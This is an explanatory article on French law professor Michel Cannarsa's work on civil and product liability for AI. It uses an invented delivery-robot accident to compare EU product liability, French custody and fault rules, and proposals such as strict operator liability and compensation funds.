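# Michel Cannarsa on civil and product liability for harm caused by AI

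## Who is Michel Cannarsa, and what has he written on liability for AI?

Michel Cannarsa is a French professor of private law and dean of the law faculty at Lyon Catholic University (UCLy). He works mainly on contracts, consumer protection and product liability, often comparing the laws of different countries. Since about 2019 he has also written on artificial intelligence, in particular on who pays when an AI system injures someone or damages their property, and what the victim must prove first. Courts and legislators in the European Union have to settle these questions.

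### From defective products to AI

Cannarsa studied liability for ordinary products before he turned to AI. In December 2003 he defended a doctoral thesis, *La responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux : étude comparative* ("Liability for defective products: a comparative study"), under a joint arrangement between Jean Moulin University in Lyon and the University of Turin. Silvia Ferreri and Olivier Moréteau supervised it, according to Cannarsa's *Curriculum Vitae*, and the Milan publisher Giuffrè published it as a 582-page book in 2005. Cannarsa is bilingual in French and Italian, and he taught seminars in comparative private law at the University of Eastern Piedmont from 1999 to 2002.

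After several years of teaching at Jean Moulin and about sixteen months as a lawyer for the national council of French notaries, he joined UCLy in 2010 and became dean of law in 2014. The university's profile page, *Michel Cannarsa*, also lists a 2020 habilitation (the French qualification for supervising doctorates) on the convergence of national and European law in the fields of obligations and new technologies. Since 2022 he has sat on the council of the European Law Institute, an association of judges, practising lawyers and scholars that drafts proposals for European legislation. The institute has taken positions on liability for AI, which are not necessarily his.

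Product liability is a subject throughout Cannarsa's publications. He wrote with Moréteau on direct claims against manufacturers in French law (2009), then alone on product liability in international sales (2016, second edition 2021) and on product liability in Asia as seen from the EU (2022). He gradually extended this work to digital technology. He organised a seminar in Lyon on "Responsabilité et numérique" (liability and digital technology) in November 2017, and gave a keynote lecture on new technologies and civil liability at King's College London in February 2019.

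Readers outside France are probably more likely to know Cannarsa as an editor of handbooks. He edited two for Cambridge University Press with Larry DiMatteo of the University of Florida and Cristina Poncibò of the University of Turin, one on smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically) in 2019 and one on AI in 2022. He and DiMatteo were also among the six editors of *The Cambridge Handbook of Lawyering in the Digital Age* (2021). A handbook on the metaverse followed in 2024, and UCLy lists another, on AI and regulation, as forthcoming. The 2022 volume contains a good deal about liability, including chapters on American and continental European tort law, autonomous vehicles and medical robots. Other scholars wrote those chapters, so their conclusions aren't evidence of Cannarsa's own views.

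### The legal terms

Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm. In a civil case the victim seeks money to make up for a loss, whereas in a criminal case a prosecutor asks the court to punish an offender. One accident can lead to both. The New Technologies Formation, an expert group that advised the European Commission, explains that civil liability matters for AI even where safety regulation is strict, because regulation cannot prevent every accident. Victims will seek compensation under private law, in particular tort law, which covers harm between people who need not have a contract with each other.

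Traditionally, compensation depends on fault, so the victim must show that the defendant behaved wrongly and that this behaviour caused the harm. A builder who leaves a trench open and unlit at night is at fault. If the builder fences and lights the trench and someone still falls in, the builder is probably not at fault, and under a pure fault rule the injured person gets nothing. Strict liability does not require wrongful behaviour, so even the careful builder pays, usually on the reasoning that whoever creates a risk, or profits from it, should bear its cost.

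Product liability is strict, which means that a producer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the victim does not prove fault. A product is defective when it fails to offer the safety that people are entitled to expect. The victim still has to prove the defect and show that it caused the injury, which may be nearly as hard as proving fault when the product's workings are difficult to inspect. Advocate's *Products liability in the European Union* (2025) says that the EU regime should in theory spare victims any argument over what a manufacturer knew or could foresee, but that "This has rarely worked." Advocate is a magazine for lawyers who represent claimants, so one would expect it to be somewhat impatient with the existing law.

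The comparative method, which gave Cannarsa's thesis its subtitle, compares how several legal systems solve the same practical problem. It cannot rely on legal labels alone, because two systems can reach the same result by different routes or use the same word for different things. Cannarsa's 2009 chapter with Moréteau covers an example, in which a customer buys a faulty machine from a shop and wants to sue the manufacturer. In English law the customer has no contract with the manufacturer, so a claim in contract ordinarily fails and the customer needs another legal basis. French law allows an *action directe*, a contractual claim directly against the manufacturer. Someone who read only English contract law, or only French tort law, would misjudge how well that country protects the buyer.

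The same way of thinking is useful for EU law. A directive sets a result that all member states must reach, but each state enacts it in its own law (called transposition), where it applies alongside national rules on proof, damages and fault that differ between countries.

### The writings on liability for AI

Five chapters deal with liability and new technology, or with the European law that surrounds it. In order of publication they are:

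- "Civil Liability and New Technologies" (2021), chapter 9 of Tridimas and Durovic's *New Directions in European Private Law* (2021), which takes up the subject of the London lecture of 2019.
- "La responsabilité civile à l'épreuve de l'IA" (2023), or "Civil liability put to the test by AI", fifteen pages in a French volume on business law and AI that Cannarsa co-edited.
- "Liability Regimes and Consumer Protection" (2023), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a book that, in the description of the Portail Universitaire du droit, helps to rethink the figure of the consumer.
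- "(Re)Shaping European Private Law" (2023), on contract and tort law as core areas of a European private law, in Janssen, Lehmann and Schulze's *The Future of European Private Law* (2023).
- "New Product Liability Directive", with the consumer-law scholar Geraint Howells, on the text that replaces the EU's product-liability law of 1985.

It is not quite certain that Cannarsa's chapter with Howells has appeared. UCLy still lists it as forthcoming in a book edited by Esther Arroyo Amayuelas and Reiner Schulze. The two editors have since published *EU Consumer Law* (2026), a commentary of some 1,500 pages, about 45 of which cover the new directive article by article. Its British edition came out in August 2026. The commentary is very likely the same project under a new title, but its table of contents lists no authors for individual parts, so attributing the section on the directive to Cannarsa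 and Howells remains a guess.

Most of these writings are available only to buyers and subscribers. Nomos, the publisher of *The Future of European Private Law*, has made public only the section headings of Cannarsa's chapter. For the other four chapters, little is public beyond titles, page numbers and tables of contents. Cambridge University Press offers free summaries, but not free full texts, of two further chapters in which he discusses AI and law more generally. Those summaries give the clearest public view of his approach, but neither includes a position on who should pay.

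### Law that lags, and technology that regulates

In *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a chapter of the handbook on lawyering, Cannarsa (2021) argues that although law has always had to follow industry, the present transformations go further than the usual economic evolution and have a "structural impact on legal rules and on legal practice". They are also so fast that a statute passed early may be out of date almost at once. He says this is why regulators around the world had so far preferred to observe the technology before proposing anything specific. He also points out that ethicists took an interest in AI well before lawyers did.

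Cannarsa then asks whether existing legal rules are adequate for the changes in the economy and society, and whether lawyers' own use of AI tools is compatible with the founding principles of the legal order. Liability falls under the first question, which he treats as open. If new rules are needed, lawyers will have to define their content and find a way to make them last as the technology changes.

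The chapter's description of legislators as watchful was already becoming outdated when it appeared in November 2021, because the European Commission had proposed its AI Act, a general regulation on AI systems, that April. The argument from obsolescence also fits technical requirements, which age quickly, better than liability law, which relies much more on broad standards. French courts have applied the Civil Code's general rule on fault, which dates from 1804, to many machines that its drafters could not have imagined.

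If a safety regulator waits, there may be no rule for a while. A French court must still decide the liability claims brought before it, because Article 4 of the Civil Code forbids judges to refuse a decision on the ground that the law is silent or unclear. If an AI system injures someone before the legislator has acted, the court will therefore apply the old rules, whether or not they give a good result. Courts may thus have to decide case by case whether existing rules can cope, long before anyone has settled the question in theory.

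In *AI and the Law*, the closing chapter of the AI handbook, Poncibò and Cannarsa (2022) express the hope that legal rules can frame the progress of AI and limit the risks of abuse. They call this hope tentative because AI challenges the theory and practice of law across legal traditions. They also argue that AI can itself be a "regulatory technology". It has normative effects, meaning that it steers what people do much as a legal rule would, and some of those effects may conflict with public laws and regulations.

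If a bank's scoring software turns down nearly everyone from certain districts (the example is not theirs), there is in practice a rule about who may borrow. No parliament voted for that rule, and it may well breach discrimination law if it falls mainly on an ethnic minority. On this view, the problem is no longer only that legislation comes late, but that by then software may already have organised people's conduct in some other way.

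Poncibò and Cannarsa make this claim about law in general, so applying it to compensation requires a further inference. The software in a vehicle or a robot determines how close the machine passes to people and when it gives way. If such machines become common, their usual behaviour may shape what people expect of them, and the legal test for a defect refers to the safety that people are entitled to expect. Manufacturers would then have some influence over the standard by which courts judge their products. Judges could resist this by relying on the word "entitled", since people may have come to tolerate less safety than they have a right to expect, but it is hard to predict how far courts would do so.

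### A delivery robot

The disputes over liability are easier to follow with one set of facts in view. The following case is invented.

A shop in Lyon buys a small robot to deliver orders to nearby customers. The robot's software keeps learning, adjusting its routes and reactions based on past journeys. It works without incident for some months. One night the manufacturer sends the robot an update over the network, which the shop does not have to approve. The shop does nothing unusual the next day, but that afternoon the robot turns sharply on a clear stretch of pavement, knocks down a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. She has no contract with the shop or the manufacturer.

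Nobody can say why the robot turned. Its records show when it turned and its sensor readings, but not whether the cause was the update, something the software had learned on the streets around the shop, or some combination of the two. The staff used the robot according to the manual, and the manufacturer tested the update before sending it out and found nothing wrong.

The date on which the robot came onto the market also matters. Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026) explains that the EU's new directive applies only to products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If this robot came onto the market earlier, the pedestrian's claim against its producer falls under the 1985 rules.

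## How do the 1985 rules on defective products, in their French form, apply to AI?

The 1985 rules are in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985). France enacted them by a statute of 19 May 1998, and they are now articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the Civil Code. They were written when products generally stayed as the factory had made them, and they still govern the pedestrian's claim if the robot came onto the market by 9 December 2026.

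### What the victim must prove, and against whom

The directive defines a product as any movable thing, even one built into another movable or into a building, and expressly includes electricity.

The producer is primarily the manufacturer, but the term also covers the maker of a component, a firm that puts its own brand on someone else's product, and a firm that imports a product into the EU to sell or lease it. A supplier is liable only if the victim cannot identify the producer, and it can avoid liability by naming the producer or its own supplier within the three months French law allows. If several firms are liable, the victim may claim the whole sum from any of them. In the robot case, the obvious defendant is the manufacturer, perhaps together with the firm that wrote the software. The shop uses the robot but does not supply it to anyone, so a claim against the shop would have to rest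 on French rules about fault or the custody of things.

The victim must prove damage as well as the defect and the causal link. Damage means death, personal injury, or harm above a threshold of 500 euros to property other than the product itself. The directive covers only property for private use. Delebecque, in *La responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux*, a French university course, notes that national law may compensate for damage to business property on the same conditions, and that French law does. The pedestrian can therefore claim for her wrist, and a neighbouring shopkeeper could claim for a broken window if the damage exceeds 500 euros. The robot's owner could not use these rules to recover the cost of the robot.

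To decide what safety a person is entitled to expect, the court considers all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, its reasonably expected use and when the producer put it into circulation. The court applies the expectations of the public at large, not those of the particular victim. A better product launched later does not by itself make the earlier one defective, so the pedestrian can't win just by showing that next year's model has better sensors.

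Even then, the producer has several defences, and two matter especially for AI. The producer can show that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. It can also rely on the development risk defence by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at that time was not enough to discover the defect.

The victim must sue within three years of the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. Her rights expire in any case ten years after the producer put that particular item into circulation, unless she has already sued. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) repeals the 1985 text, which still governs products marketed before the new rules apply. A robot marketed in early December 2026 can thus lead to claims under the old rules until December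 2036, and courts will probably still be deciding such cases some years later.

### Why France and the directive fitted badly

Member states had until 30 July 1988 to enact the directive, and France missed the deadline by almost ten years. In a 1992 report on an earlier bill, the Sénat already described the delay as considerable.

French law protected victims fairly well without the directive. A seller who knew of a hidden defect owed the buyer full damages, and the courts came to treat professional sellers as though they always knew. During the 1990s, the Court of Cassation (France's highest civil court) also developed an obligation of safety, according to an overview by BIICL, a London institute of comparative law. From a French perspective, the directive's thresholds and defences could look like a step backwards. In *Product Liability*, Bussani, Sebok and Infantino describe France as starting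 from a mixture of contract and tort, whereas England, Germany and Italy relied mainly on tort. They find that these national traditions survived the directive, which was meant to give every country the same starting point.

The statute of 1998 kept some of the French generosity, and the European Commission sued. In the CJCE's *Commission des Communautés européennes contre République française* (2002) (CJCE was then the French abbreviation for the EU's Court of Justice), the judges found three failings:

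- The statute compensated victims for property damage below 500 euros.
- It made every professional supplier liable on the same terms as the producer, even when the victim knew who the producer was.
- It barred a producer from the development risk defence, and from the defence that mandatory rules had caused the defect, if a defect appeared within ten years and the producer had not taken suitable steps to prevent its harmful consequences.

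The French government argued that the directive set only a minimum, since Article 13 preserves victims' rights under other rules. The Court disagreed because the treaty article on which the directive was based left no room for national departures, and the directive has no clause allowing stricter protection, unlike the 1993 directive on unfair contract terms. The directive therefore imposes maximum harmonisation on the points it regulates. Article 13 preserves claims on a different basis, such as fault or the warranty against hidden defects, but a state may not keep a competing general regime for defective products.

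The Court referred to undistorted competition, the free movement of goods and differences in consumer protection. Borghetti (2023), in *Taking EU Product Liability Law Seriously*, argues that a truly common market does not need harmonised product liability. If so, French victims lost some protection in 2002 for little economic benefit, although this criticises the directive's policy more than the Court's reading of it. France changed its rules on suppliers and small property claims in December 2004.

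The third failing is the most interesting for AI, because the French condition amounted to a duty to keep monitoring a product after its sale. That is roughly what one would want from a company whose software keeps learning. The Court held that a state may abolish the development risk defence but may not attach its own conditions to it. France has kept the defence, except for products derived from the human body. A robot manufacturer that ignored its machines after selling them can therefore still invoke the defence, although the victim may argue separately that this neglect was a fault.

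### Cannarsa's comparative work and the directive abroad

Cannarsa defended his thesis on defective products twenty months after this judgment, before France had corrected its provisions. His CV gives the thesis's title and jury, but not the countries he compared or his conclusions. He probably compared France and Italy, given the joint arrangement between Lyon and Turin. In 2006 he published a chapter on how France had transposed the EU's 2001 directive on general product safety. The French government had relied unsuccessfully on that directive's 1992 predecessor, among other texts, to defend its monitoring condition.

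Cannarsa's chapter on product liability in Asia appeared in a 2022 volume that grew out of a January 2017 conference in Hong Kong, where he spoke on "Products Liability in Asia: A European Perspective". *Consumer Protection in Asia*, Zhou's (2025) review of the volume, finds that EU law has significantly influenced consumer policy in the region. This assessment concerns the book as a whole, and the review does not describe Cannarsa's argument.

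According to *Product Liability in a Global Context* (2003), the many countries that had recently adopted special rules on defective products were guided by the European directive rather than American law. The article's subtitle, "the Hollow Victory of the European Model", suggests some doubt about the value of that success. *Product Liability* (2014) reports that statutes inspired by the EU model have also spread to Southeast Asia. Countries that copied the directive closely will presumably have the same difficulties with AI as France.

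### Is software a product?

The 1985 text does not mention software. The closest guidance from the Court of Justice of the European Union is its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had published a column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain but mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

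The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The advice was a service, and the printed paper was only its medium. Only a product's inherent characteristics can make it defective, and the advice was not one of them because it concerned neither the newspaper's presentation nor its use. The reader could still try other claims, such as one based on fault. Machnikowski (2022), in *Product Liability for Information products*, agrees with the result but not with all of the Court's arguments.

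Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered by the Product Liability Directive*, draws a broad conclusion from the case. Mantrov argues that if a faulty program in a heating appliance sets a house on fire, the directive applies to neither the appliance's producer nor the program's developer, because a program is not a movable thing. On that view, the pedestrian's claim would fail at the first step.

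This goes well beyond what the Court decided, and it is doubtful for the appliance. Earlier in the same note, Mantrov leaves open whether *Krone* extends to things with digital content, such as vehicles with navigation systems. The bad advice about horseradish did not make the newspaper unsafe to handle, whereas a robot's control software determines how the robot moves. The way a delivery robot drives along a pavement seems clearly inherent in it. The pedestrian would do best to argue that the defective product is the robot, which is certainly movable, and that the software caused its behaviour.

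The argument does not help everyone. The software firm could reply that it made no movable thing and so is not a producer, even of a component. If someone follows harmful medical advice from a chatbot, there may be no dangerous object, and the case looks much more like *Krone*.

### Does an unexplained turn show a defect?

If the court accepts that the robot is the product, the pedestrian must still show that it was defective, and nobody knows why it turned. Showing that the robot hit her isn't enough. The Court of Cassation held in 2013 that a product's mere involvement in the harm proves neither a defect nor its causal role, and Delebecque treats the decision as one of principle.

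The claimant may, however, rely on circumstantial evidence. In 2017 the EU Court considered a claim that a hepatitis B vaccine had caused a patient's illness, a link that medical research had neither confirmed nor ruled out. It held that a national court could consider that the illness had followed soon after the injection, that neither the patient nor the family had a history of it, and that there were a significant number of similar reports. But judges must look at the particular facts, and may not reverse the burden of proof by treating such evidence as automatically sufficient.

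The pedestrian is in some respects better placed than the vaccine patient, because it is clear that the robot broke her wrist. It is less clear whether the robot moved as it did because it was unsafe or for an innocent reason, such as a passer-by kicking it. A sharp turn on a clear pavement, during ordinary use and the day after an update, suggests a defect, and similar accidents with other robots that received the update would strengthen that inference considerably. She should not have to identify the faulty line of code, because the legal test concerns the product's safety, not the technical reason for its failure. A French court could probably find a defect on these facts, but it would not be obliged to.

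### Does behaviour learned after the sale count?

The manufacturer will answer that the robot worked for months without incident, so any defect probably arose after it left the factory. For this defence, the manufacturer only has to show that a later origin is probable. If the robot learned the dangerous reaction on the streets around the shop, the pedestrian can reply fairly convincingly that a robot capable of learning to swerve at people was already badly designed when it was sold.

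The reply is weaker if the update caused the harm. The manufacturer seems more obviously responsible because it wrote and sent the update, but the faulty code did not exist when the manufacturer put the robot into circulation. The pedestrian could argue that the update was a new product with its own date of circulation, but that again raises the question of whether software is a product.

In 2019 the New Technologies Formation proposed that producers be liable for defects that result from later changes, as long as they remain in control of the product. The proposal suggests that the experts did not think the 1985 text clearly led to this result. Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, criticise much of the group's report but call many of its observations on the existing law commendable.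 The uncertainty about the cause at least partly helps the pedestrian here, because the manufacturer must prove the defence.

### What science could have discovered

Lastly, the manufacturer may invoke the development risk defence, arguing that it tested the update and found nothing wrong. French courts had hardly ever accepted this defence before the Court of Cassation's decision of 5 May 2021. In that case, a fifteen-month-old girl had fallen seriously ill after eating raw-milk camembert that contained a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. The cheese was plainly defective, but at the time there was no method for detecting strains of that type, and this was the first outbreak that anyone had linked to raw-milk camembert. The lower courts therefore released the dairy from liability, and the Court of Cassation approved.

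People already knew that raw-milk cheese can carry harmful bacteria, but the dairy could not have discovered this particular strain. The producer of an AI system might draw the same distinction. It could argue that, although everyone knows learning software can behave unexpectedly, no available test could have revealed that this update, combined with what this robot had learned, would make it turn when the pavement was clear.

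The robot manufacturer's own clean test results would still not be enough to establish the defence. The defence depends on the scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, so it fails if a simulation method known elsewhere in the industry would have exposed the problem. The camembert decision is also rather weak support for a general rule, because the Court of Cassation approved the lower courts' conclusion without much reasoning of its own. Delebecque remarks that the outcome may seem shocking to the child's parents.

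### Who can prove it?

The manufacturer has most of the evidence on these points, including the code, the test results and the reports from other robots. The 1985 directive does not require it to show them to the victim. A French judge can order an expert examination before trial under Article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure, but the expert may not be able to work out from the robot's records why it turned.

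Bertolini and Episcopo point out that a victim without technical knowledge must pay consultants for it, with no guarantee of success. They find that the directive works mainly for simple products, very large losses (as with medicines and medical devices) and sophisticated parties. Disputes over technically advanced products reach court less often under the directive, partly because the damages are small compared with the cost of the case. Compensation for a broken wrist, for example, could easily be less than the cost of an expert analysis of the robot's software.

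## Who should pay when an AI system causes harm, and must fault be shown?

Cannarsa has devoted three chapters to civil liability and new technology, but the publicly available material shows only how he frames the question, not how he answers it. The 2021 chapter appears among contributions on regulating AI and blockchain. The title of the 2023 French chapter puts civil liability "to the test" of AI, which leaves open whether existing law is adequate. The English chapter from that year deals with private enforcement and follows chapters on public authorities and procedure, according to the table of contents on the bookseller Libeurop's website. In that setting, a claim for damages is also a way for consumers to enforce the law themselves.

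The headings of Cannarsa's chapter on contract and tort law, in Janssen and colleagues, describe the two fields as "the law of the market" and refer to a "fight against fragmentation of the single market" and a "Common Digital Law". He therefore seems to favour common European rules over separate national ones. That view is about who should legislate, and it is compatible with making either the producer or the user of an AI system pay, with or without fault.

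### What French law already offers the pedestrian

Besides product liability, the pedestrian with the broken wrist has three other routes under French law, all much older than delivery robots. Judges and lawyers are still working out how to handle such claims. In June 2025 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2025) gave practitioners a sheet on assessing losses from the use of AI. It offers a few practical pointers, and the court expects to revise it.

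Article 1240 of the Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes harm to compensate for it. Ordinary carelessness is enough, but the pedestrian has to show it. The shop followed the manual and the manufacturer tested its update. She could argue that the tests were inadequate, or that the manufacturer ignored reports of other robots swerving, if there were any. *Les régimes de responsabilité à l'épreuve de l'IA*, a chapter in a French book on AI, gives two reasons why a search for fault may fail: many people influence what an AI system does, and with machine learning there isn't always an identifiable breach. On these facts, probably nobody has to pay under Article 1240.

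Detailed safety rules might help a victim. Koch, Borghetti and colleagues (2022), who did not include Cannarsa, responded to the Commission on behalf of the European Law Institute in *European Commission's Public Consultation on Civil Liability*. They point out that the more precisely the law defines proper conduct, the easier it is for a victim to prove fault.

Custody is a much better route. Article 1242 makes people liable for harm caused by things in their custody, and the courts have built a general rule of strict liability on that short phrase. In 1896 the Court of Cassation held the owner of a tugboat liable for a boiler explosion that killed a mechanic, although the cause was a hidden construction defect. In 1930, in a case about a department store's lorry that had knocked down a girl, it held that a custodian does not escape liability by proving that it did nothing wrong or that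 the cause of the accident remains unknown.

The second half of that ruling applies almost perfectly to the robot. The pedestrian only has to show that the robot was moving, that it hit her, and that the shop had custody of it, which courts presume if the shop owns it. The shop can avoid liability by proving that an external event it could neither foresee nor resist caused the accident, but a flaw in the robot's own software isn't external, so the shop pays.

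The best defence for a user sued as custodian of an AI system is that it did not control the part of the system that caused the harm. French lawyers sometimes divide custody into custody of behaviour, which belongs to whoever uses the thing, and custody of structure, which stays with whoever determines its inner workings, usually the manufacturer. The Court of Cassation opened the way to this division in a 1956 case about an oxygen cylinder that exploded on delivery. The carrier had held the cylinder but had no control over what happened inside it.

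This line is hard to draw for a robot. The software is part of its structure, the sharp turn is its behaviour, and whatever it learned on the streets around the shop is arguably both. The update helps the shop's argument, because a manufacturer that can alter the robot overnight without asking has kept more control over its product than the maker of a gas cylinder does.

If the argument succeeds, though, the pedestrian may be unable to rely on custody at all. In July 2018 the Court of Cassation held that victims cannot bring a custody claim against a producer once the product is in circulation, because such a claim necessarily rests on a safety defect and so duplicates product liability. Judges who foresee this have a good reason to leave custody with the shop. Article 1243 of the Civil Code already takes a similar approach to animals, making an owner liable for harm done by an escaped dog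 even though nobody was directing it. Koch and colleagues also discuss a possible parallel between AI and animals.

The road-accident law of 5 July 1985, which applies when a motor vehicle is involved in a traffic accident, is more generous to victims still. Neither the driver nor the custodian can plead an unforeseeable event or the act of a third party, and a pedestrian's own carelessness does not reduce her compensation for injury unless it was inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident. Courts have treated a ride-on lawnmower as a motor vehicle, so a delivery robot may well qualify. Since the robot has no driver, the shop would then owe compensation as custodian. The shop might have no motor insurance, because EU law does not require it for machines that cannot exceed 14 kilometres an hour.

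On either basis the shop pays first, whether or not it was at fault, and then has to decide whether to claim against the manufacturer. If it does, all the difficulties of the unexplained turn arise again, this time between two businesses. Koch and colleagues suggest that special rules for AI may matter more for this second claim than for the victim's.

Marjolaine Monot-Fouletier is more pessimistic in *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* (2022), a chapter of the AI handbook that Cannarsa co-edited. She argues that autonomous driving spreads liability over the system's designers and managers, the authority that approved it, the vehicle's manufacturer, the operator of the intelligent road network and the driver. She doubts that traditional liability rules can still guarantee compensation. Her doubt seems overstated for a French pedestrian, because the 1985 law does not depend on fault.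 It is more justified for the owner of a self-driving car who is hurt when the car leaves the road. If no other vehicle is involved, the owner has nobody to claim from under the 1985 law and must work out which of the many possible defendants is liable.

### Producer or operator

In *Are Existing Tort Theories Ready for AI?* (2022), the handbook's chapter on Continental Europe, Jonas Knetsch treats the issue as one of adapting the legal framework to accidents caused by learning machines. Some of that framework, such as French custody law, needs little adapting. But it is not obvious that the shop should ultimately bear the cost, and most other member states have no rule as broad.

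The producer is a good candidate to pay because it chose the design, ran the tests and wrote the update. It can compare reports from every robot it has sold, while the shop knows only about its own. The producer can also add the expected cost of accidents to the price.

Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, accepts that product liability seems to be the only existing general rule able to trace harm back to the firms that design autonomous machines and profit from them, but thinks it does this badly. Victims have brought few cases and won fewer. There is also no evidence that product liability makes producers invest more in safety, whereas safety regulation and concern for reputation do play a part.

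The small number of cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Koch and colleagues note that victims in most member states largely ignored the 1985 Directive in its first decades because national law already gave them alternatives. The shortage of judgments may partly mean that victims, like the pedestrian, had a better claim available. The finding on safety investment is harder to answer because it undermines one of the main reasons for making the producer pay.

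Bertolini (2025) proposes that a single operator be strictly liable for harm caused by a high-risk AI system. The operator is the entity that controls the system and benefits economically from its use. The victim would bring her claim against that operator and would not need to prove a defect or work out which of several firms had caused the accident. The operator would insure itself, include the cost in its prices and recover what it could from others in the supply chain. Bertolini's 2020 study, also titled *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, placed strict liability on whoever could best control and manage the risk, and applied this approach to four technologies. The 2025 version should be easier to use, since parties could argue for a long time under the 2020 approach over who could best manage the risk.

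It still leaves some room for argument. The shop sends the robot out and profits from the deliveries, but the manufacturer also profits and can change the robot's software overnight. Bertolini would also accept a definition that refers to both the "provider" and the "deployer" of a system, the AI Act's terms for the firm that develops it and the firm that uses it. Both companies could then be held liable, which would somewhat weaken the idea of a single defendant.

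The limit to high-risk systems may also leave some victims without cover. According to Chiara Gallese, the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act classified smart robots as high-risk. If that is right, the pedestrian would be covered. Someone who followed a general chatbot's dangerous medical advice might well not be, and would then have to rely on the ordinary law.

Even with a clear definition, legislators would have to justify special treatment for AI. Koch and colleagues ask why people harmed by a self-driving car should find it easier to obtain compensation than people harmed by a traditional one. They don't rule out a good reason, and one could be that it is usually possible to find out what a human driver did but often impossible to find out why a learning system acted as it did. In France, the problem hardly arises for road accidents, because both victims can obtain compensation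 without showing fault. It would arise in medicine, where doctors are ordinarily liable only for fault. Special rules for AI could leave a patient misdiagnosed by a program better off than one whose doctor made the same mistake.

Bertolini's plan also depends on insurers. In *AI facts are often poorly reported, chains of responsibility are opaque*, an interview about a Paris conference on AI liability, Billion (2026) says that insurance companies are failing to develop a model for this liability. Billion is mainly concerned with software that spreads through companies' information systems, and treats devices such as autonomous cars as a minority of cases. A delivery robot is probably easier to insure, because it resembles things insurers already know.

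The single-operator rule would change little for the pedestrian, since the shop already pays. Bertolini's better argument is that general tort law can usually deal with a new kind of accident, but people cannot predict the result, and it varies between European countries. Germany had already legislated on automated driving when Bertolini wrote, and Italy was considering a bill on AI. A firm that sells the same robot in both countries may face different rules on who pays.

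### Keeping fault, but making it easier to prove

The usual argument for requiring fault is that a firm should not have to pay if it took every reasonable precaution. Koch and colleagues, who do not insist on fault, warn that rules which favour victims too much could discourage innovation. A legislator can keep the fault requirement and still help victims by shifting the burden of proof.

In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed that operators of high-risk AI systems be strictly liable and that other operators be liable unless they proved that they were not at fault. An operator could prove this by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed the available updates.

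If the delivery robot fell into the lower class, the shop could probably show all of this. The pedestrian would not have to search for evidence but would still receive nothing, because nobody was careless. Making fault easier to prove helps victims when somebody was careless and holds the documents that would reveal it, but not when an accident happens despite proper care. Learning systems may well cause many such accidents.

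Bertolini still accepts a clearly defined fault rule for high-risk systems as second best. The Commission's two proposals of September 2022 combined product liability with easier proof of fault. Sénéchal considers in *Quelles responsabilités pour le recours à l'IA dans l'exploitation du robot ?* that the proposals only partly settle who is liable when a firm uses AI to run a robot.

Frank Pasquale argues that whether fault must be shown should depend on the machine's role. In *Liability Standards for Medical Robotics and AI* (2022), another chapter of the handbook, he considers strict liability more appropriate than negligence when AI or a robot replaces a physician, but prefers a less stringent standard when it assists a professional. There is some logic in dropping the fault requirement when a hospital removes the doctor's judgement, because it also removes the person whose conduct a court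 would examine. Pasquale also wants to encourage technology that complements professionals' skills, and his rule would make replacing them relatively more expensive.

The delivery robot replaces a courier, so by this test somebody should pay even if nobody was at fault. This is fairly close to the existing law on human couriers. If a shop employee had carelessly run into the pedestrian, the shop would have had to pay as the employer, however carefully it had chosen and trained the employee.

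Pasquale's line is harder to draw when a person supervises the system. Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, asks who should compensate someone harmed by software that a human-resources professional supervises: the developer, the company that procured the software, or the supervisor? Suppose the supervisor approves two hundred results an hour. The software is then making the decisions in practice, even if it officially only assists, and its vendor has a strong incentive to keep the supervisor in place if doing so avoids strict liability. Billion describes the few human decision-makers left in automated management as "moral buffers" or even scapegoats. A court could examine whether the supervisor had the time and information to disagree, but arguing about supervision would cost the parties about as much as arguing about fault.

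### The machine itself, or a fund

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. Companies are a precedent, since a company owns assets and its creditors ordinarily sue it rather than its shareholders. If every robot had its own capital or insurance, the pedestrian would have an obvious defendant and would not need to trace the sharp turn to a particular firm.

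But a robot has only the money that somebody gives it. Whoever funded it would in effect be paying, and capping the robot's capital would cap that person's liability. A manufacturer could sell thousands of underfunded robots and leave badly injured victims without full compensation. Compulsory insurance for the shop or the manufacturer would provide the same money without creating a new legal person. Bertolini also criticizes the idea of making robots legal persons, and rejects the assumption that victims have no protection merely because no special rules exist.

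A compensation fund can pay victims when liability law leaves them with nobody to claim against. France has long had a fund for victims of uninsured drivers, and since 2002 it has had a public scheme for serious medical accidents in which nobody was at fault. For AI, a fund would be most useful where a producer successfully invokes the development risk defence. The victim then bears the loss from a danger that nobody could have discovered, although everyone may benefit from the technology.

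The main objection to a fund is that it can weaken firms' incentive to take care. If taxpayers finance it, or if every developer pays the same levy, a careless firm pays no more than a careful one unless the fund later recovers the money. Funds also tend to limit what they cover. The French medical scheme generally requires a permanent impairment above 24 per cent or about six months off work, so a similar fund for AI might pay the pedestrian nothing for her wrist.

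Cannarsa came close to this subject in 2021, in a six-page article on the EU's negotiations with the makers of Covid-19 vaccines. Its subtitle, given in UCLy's French list of his works, is a question about a move from a "Brussels effect" in product liability (the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders) to a compensation mechanism based on European solidarity. He had written about collective compensation before, in a 2006 chapter on financial compensation for catastrophes that UCLy also lists. Neither title shows that he supports a compensation fund or would apply the idea to AI. His work deals most directly with product liability, from his thesis to the chapter with Howells on the new directive.

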